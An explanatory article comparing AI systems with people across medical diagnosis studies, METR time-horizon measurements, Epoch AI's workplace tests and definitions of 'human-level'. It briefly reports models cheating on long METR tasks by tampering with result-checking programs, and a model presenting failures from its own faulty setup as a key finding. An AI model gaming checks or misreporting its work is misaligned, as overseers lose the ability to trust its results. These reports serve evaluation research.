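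Even when a biopsy has confirmed a cancer, an AI that flagged the scan may have marked the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined where an AI had placed its marks on the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers. The AI had marked the cancer in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A study that recorded only whether the AI flagged each scan would count 27 cancers as found instead of 16, although a doctor who followed up a wrong mark might well find nothing and send the woman home.

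Few studies check for this. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations. Only one study reported whether the AI's marks were in the right place, and only one reported whether the software had failed to process any images.

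## Language models compared with doctors

A radiologist and an image-reading AI start from the same finished image. But most doctors have to work out what is wrong by asking questions and ordering tests, and their success depends partly on how the patient answers. Researchers have compared language models with doctors in three settings, each requiring more adaptation than the last.

In a finished written case, someone else has already gathered the history and test results. The model reads them and names a diagnosis or a plan, so it doesn't have to adapt. In a sequential case, it starts with a few sentences and chooses each question or test based on the answers so far. In a conversation with a real person, it must also adapt to how that person talks, noticing what they leave out and rephrasing what they misunderstand.

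### Emergency patients on paper

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced doctors on the records of 79 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the doctors each listed likely diagnoses for every patient at three stages. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and usually couldn't tell. The table shows how many lists contained the right diagnosis or a very close one, calculated from the reported percentages.

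| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival | 52 (66%) | 43 (54%) | 38 (48%) |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 55 (70%) | 48 (61%) | 40 (51%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 63 (80%) | 60 (76%) | 54 (68%) |

The o1 model did better at every stage, but its lead over the first doctor shrank from nine patients to three as more information became available. That doctor also did better at admission than o1 had done on arrival. The size of the model's advantage therefore depends on the stage at which the researchers compare them.

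*Science* published the study in April 2026. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the main result as 67% for the model, o1, and 55% for doctors. o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model had only the electronic records and the limited information available to doctors at the time. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, stressed that it handled "messy real-world data". Such data makes the test much harder than a textbook case. Still, hospital staff had already questioned and examined these patients and decided what to write down. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions often depend on urgency and immediate treatment, not on the exact diagnosis.

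Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of score matters. On 20 teaching cases, the model earned full marks for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior doctors. The researchers also measured how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the ones that are dangerous to overlook, the model and the doctors listed from the first description of each patient. The model listed a median of 92%, which was not significantly more than the doctors listed. That comparison covered only 18 cases, so it could have missed a real difference, but it showed nothing like the model's large lead in written reasoning.

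### Choosing what to ask and test

In Microsoft's test, the model has to gather the information itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive ones. The model or doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

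A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If the case doesn't mention a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the final diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

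Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the favoured diagnosis, one watches the costs and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 alone settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

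For the human comparison, 21 generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked through the 56 most recent cases using the same gatekeeper. They could not use search engines, online references or language models. In October 2026, *Science* published a newer version of the study that also tested doctors who could use references. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese column, gives the most detailed account of its results.

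| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **2025 version** | | |
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| **2026 version** | | |
| Doctors without references | 22% | – |
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
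| MAI-DxO using GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO using GPT-5, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The 2026 version added records of 325 emergency patients, on which MAI-DxO scored about 80% and doctors about 47%. The system did about as well as it had on the journal's cases, while the doctors did considerably better than they had on those cases. If the doctors had references both times, changing the cases cut the system's lead from 47 percentage points to 33.

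The journal's cases also can't measure false alarms because, as Nori and colleagues point out, none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Suppose a system finds 83% of serious rare diseases but wrongly diagnoses such a disease in 5% of people without one. It would score 83% on the journal's cases, but among 1,000 clinic patients, ten of whom have such a disease, it would find about eight and wrongly diagnose about 50 others.

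### Doctors without references or colleagues

Nori and colleagues barred doctors from the internet because the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. They acknowledge that the ban was unrealistic, since doctors do look things up.

In the 2026 figures, access to references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%. The ban on references had made the original baseline unfairly low, but lifting it closed a little less than a quarter of the gap with MAI-DxO.

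Brodeur and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On five cases about treatment decisions, doctors who could use medical references and internet search had a median score of 34%, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, had a median of 86%. On six diagnostic cases, the medians were 74% for doctors and 97% for o1-preview, though the estimated difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

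Not being able to consult colleagues may have hurt the doctors more. The journal picks difficult cases from every branch of medicine, and a generalist would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether an AI system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team.

One objection to this comparison is that GPT-5 has some knowledge of every specialty and a generalist doesn't. A group of specialists would surely do better than 36%, but we can't tell from these figures how much better. It matters less that MAI-DxO had a panel of five while each doctor worked alone, because one model plays all five roles and GPT-5 without the panel still scored 78.9%.

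So the comparison is a reasonably fair test of a generalist working alone, but not of the diagnosis a patient with a mysterious illness would eventually get from a good hospital.

### Patients who are hard to interview

Microsoft's gatekeeper, which Nori and colleagues call an "oracle", is easier to question than most patients. It answers in clinical language, has access to the whole history and always interprets questions correctly.

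*VeriSim* (2026) replaces the oracle with simulated patients who communicate less well, and compares each model's accuracy with clear patients and with "noisy" ones.

| Model | Clear patients | Noisy patients | Extra turns needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 36% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 35% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 50% |

These older, openly available medical models each lost between 16 and 22 points, although their medical knowledge hadn't changed. A diagnostic score depends on who is answering the questions, just as a game rating depends on the opponents.

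The Elo formula shows roughly how well the comparison with games holds. If a correct diagnosis counts as a win against the patient, the noisy patients were 133 rating points "stronger" than the clear ones for Meditron, 139 for OpenBioLLM and 159 for BioMistral. Bad communication therefore lowered every model's score a lot, but by fairly similar amounts in rating points, and the models stayed in the same order.

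Doctors might be affected differently, because they interview confused and forgetful people every day. If a doctor scored 75% with the clear patients and 68% with the noisy ones, the two larger models would beat that doctor in the first test and lose in the second. Researchers would have to give doctors and models the same difficult patients to find out whether the effect differs.

They would also need patients who behave like real ones. Human raters gave VeriSim's conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism, but simulated patients can be unrealistic as a group even when each conversation is believable. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares about 1,000 real chatbot conversations from 16 fields with conversations in which simulated users had the same tasks. It concludes that simulation may make chatbots look better than they are.

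One likely reason is that simulated people are too helpful. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, cites earlier findings that simulated patients can be cooperative and improve quickly, which inflates the scores of the systems counselling them. An AI system that does well with simulated patients may therefore do worse with real ones, even if the simulation deliberately includes some confusion.

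Tests with real patients have begun. DoNews describes a study at Beth Israel in which 98 people chatted by text with Google's AMIE from home and then saw a doctor, who could read the conversation or a summary beforehand. Another doctor supervised every chat live. This feasibility study mainly tested whether such interviews can work in a clinic. Because the supervising doctor could step in, it couldn't show what would happen to patients who consulted the system alone.

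### Harmful advice and missing advice

A correct diagnosis can still come with bad advice. Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded the advice itself, using 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed about 42 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three doctors rated how much good or harm each action would do.

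This let the researchers separate errors of *commission* (recommending something harmful) from errors of *omission* (failing to recommend something the patient needs). In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously trying the drug again, while GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist.

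The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools. The clinical tools, which look up medical literature before answering, had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the 100 cases, a higher rate than for any model. Doing nothing can't cause an error of commission, so about 37 cases must have contained a step that was dangerous to leave out. If omissions made up 80% of the worst model's severe errors too, that model missed such a step in roughly half of those cases.

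The grading probably overstates the number of omissions. The automatic grader often counted a step as missing when the model had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add unprompted. But Wu and colleagues consider omissions especially dangerous because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one, so a doctor who could question a bad suggestion may never notice a missing one.

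All the models also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. So even when a model is given a finished written case, its score depends somewhat on who wrote the case.

### When models are safer than doctors

Wu and colleagues then gave the same cases to 101 generalist doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two using internet search and medical references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

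The main score combined how many of the needed steps a plan included with how many of its recommendations were appropriate. Severe items counted 24 times as much as mild ones. Suppose a patient needs one critical step and four minor ones. A plan whose recommendations are all appropriate scores 0.25 if it leaves out only the critical step, and 0.92 if it leaves out only the four minor ones.

Many AI systems working alone scored higher than the doctors, including doctors who had AI help. By this measure, the better systems give safer advice on average than generalists. The usual complaint about missing references doesn't apply here.

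Two features of the test favour the models. Every case began as a question that a generalist had decided to send to a specialist, so all the problems were ones that generalists found hard. Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to straightforward visits. The scoring also rewards spelling everything out, which takes a busy doctor more effort than it takes a model. The researchers found that penalising long answers hardly changed the models' ranking, but this is little evidence of how doctors would compare with them.

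### What doctors do with AI advice

Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' scores only modestly, partly because many hardly used it. Only 72 of the 101 doctors sent the supplied assistant any messages, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. They also left many of its good suggestions out of their plans.

If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' own plans and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. The doctors and GPT-5.4 each contributed useful steps that the other missed.

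An older comparison found an even starker result on the six diagnostic cases that Brodeur and colleagues later reused. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors using GPT-4 had 76% and doctors with ordinary references had 74%. Nearly all of the model's advantage disappeared when a doctor had the final say. On the five treatment cases, however, doctors using GPT-4 scored about the same as the model alone (41% and 42%), and doctors with ordinary references scored 34%.

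A hospital can't tell from a model's score alone how much the model will help its doctors. That depends on whether the doctors ask it the right questions and can recognise a good suggestion, including one they hadn't thought of.

### Triage that is too cautious or too lax

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A system can err by sending people to hospital unnecessarily or by telling them to wait when they shouldn't, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

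Two hypothetical triage tools each sort 1,000 callers, 50 of whom need emergency care. The cautious tool sends all 50 to hospital, along with 100 people who don't need to go. The lax one sends 80 people unnecessarily and misses 20 emergencies. Both are 90% accurate. In a group where half the people need emergency care, the same error rates would make the cautious tool 95% accurate and the lax one 76%.

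Recent evidence suggests that health chatbots can be too lax. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three on WhatsApp, which screen for breathing problems in India, support people with hearing problems in South Africa and coach people with diabetes in Kenya. Over more than 5,000 turns with simulated users in several languages, both a specialised medical model and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude showed "de-escalation risk", which presumably means that they lowered their estimate of how urgent a problem was when they shouldn't have. A test with a single written question could easily miss this, because the first answer might be fine.

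Vague complaints may be the hardest to sort. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, argues that AI systems can be good at spotting someone at risk of a heart attack but fail a woman who says only that she feels "just off". This is a columnist's argument rather than a measurement, but it fits VeriSim's finding that models do worse when patients communicate badly. Testing a tool mostly on clear symptoms would overstate its safety for people who can't describe theirs.

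### Whether the same patients lose out

Even if a model makes fewer serious errors than doctors, replacing doctors with the model could harm patients whom the doctors would have treated correctly.

Brodeur and colleagues' emergency results are consistent with very different overlaps between o1's errors and a doctor's. When patients arrived, o1 missed the diagnosis in 27 of 79 and the first doctor missed it in 36. If the doctor also missed all 27 of o1's patients, switching to o1 would help nine people and hurt nobody. The scores would be the same if they had no misses in common, but switching would then help 36 people and hurt 27. If their misses were unrelated, they would overlap in about 12 patients, but the true overlap is probably larger because obscure illnesses are hard for everyone.

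Wu and colleagues found that doctors and GPT-5.4 made complementary errors, but they compared individual recommendations, so the finding doesn't establish whether the two fail the same patients. Suppose a patient needs both an urgent scan and a change of medicine. The doctor orders only the scan, and the model recommends only the new medicine. Both have failed the patient, so a count of shared failures would suggest that a second opinion is useless, even though combining the two plans would give the patient everything they need.

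Models from different companies also seem to have partly different blind spots. In the same study, scores rose by 2.6 percentage points more when another company's model reviewed an answer than when a model reviewed its own.

Microsoft and Beth Israel plan a study that could show which patients doctors and the AI system MAI-DxO each assess incorrectly. According to DoNews, emergency patients will talk directly to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. If they publish the results for each patient, others will be able to count how many patients only the doctor, only the system, or both assessed incorrectly.

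## Measuring AI agents in human working hours

Most of the medical tests grade a single answer. On a long computer task, an AI agent (a model that runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next) may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, puts tasks of all lengths on one scale by measuring how long each takes a human expert. It then reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the number of hours a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

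A ten-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for a day as a human colleague could. METR itself gives most of the reasons.

### From human hours to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task in human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed when checking the task for faults.

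The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the experts. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of forty-hour tasks.

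This is the Elo formula with tasks in place of opponents and the logarithm of the human time in place of the opponent's rating. When β is 1, doubling a task's length has the same effect as adding 120 points to an opponent's rating. The method therefore assumes that each doubling makes a task harder for the model by the same amount.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, using 228 tasks, 26 AI systems and a model that let the increase vary. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere it rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects how past progress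 is interpreted, since the leading models' horizons are now far beyond 30 minutes.

A model that succeeds on half of the tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another model could have the same horizon but fail on different tasks.

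### Whose hours they are

The experts start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says that someone already familiar with the work would probably be faster. The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with complete instructions and a result that a program can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

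Horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model had a ten-hour horizon in software and a horizon a thousand times shorter in another field, the shorter one would be 36 seconds.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. Combining small tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one.

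The comparison also favors people, because the human times come only from successful attempts. Suppose four experts try a task, two finish in eight hours and two give up. The task counts as eight hours long, so a model that succeeds at it half the time has an eight-hour horizon and matches the experts' success rate. If all four experts had finished in eight hours, the model would have the same horizon but only half their success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

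### The latest estimates

Horizons have become harder to measure as they have grown. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take that estimate literally. The model had solved nearly everything in the test, so few tasks remained that could distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 30-hour one.

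The long tasks also have the least reliable human times. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 long tasks but had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

Longer tasks give models more opportunity to cheat, for example by tampering with the program that checks the result. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR has people check suspicious runs and correct the scores, so its time horizons should exclude the cheating they catch.

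Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, using a collection with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6, but within that estimate's confidence interval.

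### A constant chance of failure

An employer usually needs work to succeed more than half the time. Reaching a higher success rate requires giving the model shorter tasks, and how much shorter depends on how its failures are spread across tasks of different lengths.

The simplest answer comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. A task twice as long gives it twice as many chances to fail, so its success rate is

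S = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the human time and h is again the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, which is why Ord calls h a half-life. The model would fit an agent that has to complete a long chain of steps, each with a similar small chance of an error it can't recover from.

An agent with a horizon of 10 hours has about a 0.12% chance of failure for each minute of human time. It is 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3.2 hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of under 9 minutes.

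Now imagine a worker whose failure rate falls as the task goes on, with

S = 2^(−(t/h)^0.5)

The agent and the worker both succeed at half of ten-hour tasks. On 2.5-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 84% of the time and the worker 71%. On 40-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 6% of the time and the worker 25%. The worker is more likely to fail early, perhaps by misunderstanding the assignment, but more likely to finish once past the first part. If both have completed the first ten hours of a twenty-hour task, the worker has a 75% chance of finishing and the agent 50%.

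Ord's formula fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but later analysis did not support it. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that replaced the 0.5 in the worker's formula with a number k, estimated from the data. A constant failure rate would give k = 1. Every AI model had a k significantly below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37.

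The table shows what these values imply if everyone has a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | 2.5-hour tasks | 10-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks | 80% reliable up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 6% | 3.2 hours |
| Typical AI model (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 20% | 1.5 hours |
| Invented worker (k = 0.5) | 71% | 50% | 25% | 1.0 hour |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 31% | 28 minutes |

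If these values are right, a model with the same horizon as a person would do better on short tasks and worse on long ones. Improvements in AI have so far reduced the failure rate throughout the task, while k has changed little. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. He was puzzled when its estimated k was similar to that of other models, and he suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

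A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce these values of k even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. The analysis compares success on tasks of different lengths and doesn't track when each attempt went wrong, so it can't show which explanation is right. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task, but its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the others. It would fail at 25% of one-hour tasks. If the tasks were an hour longer, only 17% of the attempts that survived the first hour would fail in the second, because most of them would be on the easier tasks.

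The human data also mix results from many people. Combining strong and weak experts lowers k in the same way, which may explain part of the difference between 0.37 and 0.6.

Time horizons at high reliability are the hardest to estimate. Hamilton found that his formula predicts a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, though METR's curve fits the data slightly better. With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours, his formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's formula because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

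### RE-Bench and the effect of more time

RE-Bench, an earlier METR test released in November 2024, gave people and agents the same amount of time and compared what they achieved. It had seven machine learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster. Participants could keep improving their scores, so extra time was useful.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high. Time limits also changed how well people did against Leela's odds bots.

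Those results are out of date. METR has included RE-Bench tasks in its time-horizon tests, and leading models, which once trailed experts after eight hours, can now complete some tasks that take a person a week. People therefore probably need well over eight hours to overtake agents now. A time horizon can't show how long they need, because it doesn't measure how much a model or a person gains from additional time.

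People still do better than AI models on some tasks that require judgment, even short ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

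One reason, the article suggests, is that developers improve models by letting them practise and rewarding success. This works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to become clear. A program can check METR's main tasks, so they are the kind on which models have been able to practise most.

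### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models work that its employees regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how staff graded the results against a list of what they would require of a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each averaging 65%.

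*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on these two models and four others. The two nearly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, but when people graded their work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

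The models often reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

In the October round, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from but drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a clean, simple one.

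Both pieces of work would have needed correction. Anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, but a reviewer would have to check how the model ran the experiment to discover that a finding comes from a faulty setting.

The time it takes to check a model's work affects how much time the model saves. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, the model succeeds half the time, and the employee has to redo every failure from scratch. If checking takes one hour, the employee spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 hours per task. If checking takes six hours, the average is 11 hours, which is longer than doing the work without the model, even though the model's horizon is the same in both cases.

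For similar reasons, Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

This test doesn't support broad conclusions about employment. Epoch is a small research organisation with its own style and standards, and an accounting firm might rank the same models differently. The test also has few tasks. If all 11 tasks in the October round had equal weight, a model that went from complete failure to complete success on two of them would raise its average by 18 points, about the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

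The finding that no model met the standard on any task also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the ones that remain, however much of Epoch's work they have taken over.

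### Tracking progress with a consistent yardstick

The main defence of time horizons is that they can measure progress without equating a model with a person. Cotra considers them the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Few people know what a five-point gain on a coding test means, but most can picture the difference between a five-minute task and a five-hour one.

Measured time horizons can show the correct growth rate even if every horizon is off by the same factor. Cotra gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If METR's experts took twice as long as a company's own employees would, the horizons in employee hours would be 2.5 and 6. The second is still 2.4 times the first, so the doubling time doesn't change.

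ErnestScribbler tested this defence by varying how METR calculates human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when they were based on experts who were consistently faster or slower, within the normal range. By that measure, METR's data are better evidence that models are improving quickly than that any particular model can do a day's work.

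The defence fails if the errors in human times depend on task length. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best experts, those tasks would appear too short compared with the easy ones, and the models' progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Guessed times for the longest tasks could also distort the trend in either direction, and METR has found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

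Even an accurate trend applies only to the kind of work in the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and extrapolated the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are doubtful. Gaps this large are consistent with METR's warning that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work.

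Naam's comparison of growth challenges the defence more directly. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short time, but if the difference in growth continues, the doubling time on METR's tasks will overstate how quickly AI is improving at the work OpenAI's staff give it.

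## What "human-level" can mean

An AI system can match a person on a benchmark score, a chess rating or a time horizon, but each match supports a different claim. The table lists six possible meanings of "human-level".

| Meaning | Evidence that would establish it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same average score on a fixed test | People and the system take the same test under comparable conditions | Which items each gets wrong |
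| A stated place in a named group of people | A fair sample of that group takes the test or plays the system | Its place in any other group |
| At least as good on every item or against every opponent | Many attempts at each item, or many games against each opponent | How bad its errors are |
| No serious error that a competent person would avoid | Graded errors, and determined attempts to provoke more | Its average score |
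| The same errors as people | An item-by-item comparison with several people | Whether those errors are acceptable |
| Able to replace a person in a role | A trial in the role, including its costs | Whether it matches the person at any one task |

Few of these meanings follow from any of the others. A system that does at least as well as a person on every item also has at least as high an average, but a system with a higher average can still do worse on many items.

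### Equal scores, and whose score

Researchers judge whether a system matches humans on a test by comparing its score with a *human baseline*, the measured score of a group of people. That baseline depends on who took the test and under what conditions, and changing either can reverse the result of the comparison.

The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues claimed in a paper's title that their program had surpassed human-level performance on it. The human error rate usually cited, 5.1%, comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It is the score of one person, who labelled 1,500 images with up to five guesses for each. A second person, who had practised less and labelled 258 images, had an error rate of 12.0%. A program with an error rate of 7% would therefore count as worse than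 human by the first person's score and better than human by the second's.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison. Five of the researchers trained for two months, then each labelled 2,000 images using a written guide and 100 example photographs per category. They had one guess per image, but any correct label counted, because a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse. Their error rates are therefore not comparable with the 5.1%.

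On the 1,000 images from the original ImageNet collection, the best labeller had an error rate of 2.8% and the best model 4.5%, but the model beat two of the five labellers. When Shankar and colleagues left out the 118 dog breeds, the best labeller's error rate fell to 1.3% and the model's only to 4.0%.

These figures imply that the labeller identified about 86% of the dogs and the model about 92%. If dogs had made up more than about a third of the test instead of 12%, the model would have outscored the labeller. That threshold is rough because the sample had only about 118 dog photographs.

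The test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways in which a game between a person and a program can be unfair:

- what each can see
- what actions each can take, and how fast
- how much each has practised
- what knowledge each has received from others
- how much computation each can use
- whether emotion and fatigue affect each
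- how much each knows about the wider world

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II when it could see the whole visible map at once. The developers then made it move a camera around the map, as people do, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. One match isn't enough to show that the camera caused the loss, but the two results measure performance under different conditions.

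Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require a program that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. That seems right, but few practical questions require complete fairness, and the test conditions should depend on the claim being tested. A hospital that wants to know whether software finds more tumours should count the software's immunity to fatigue, but the same immunity is a distraction for a psychologist who wants to know whether a program reasons as people do.

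*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions can change a human baseline. People answered 960 two-choice questions about images, taken from ten AI benchmarks. Those who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 66.9% right, and 13 of the 20 models tested did better. Those who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0% right, and only six models did better.

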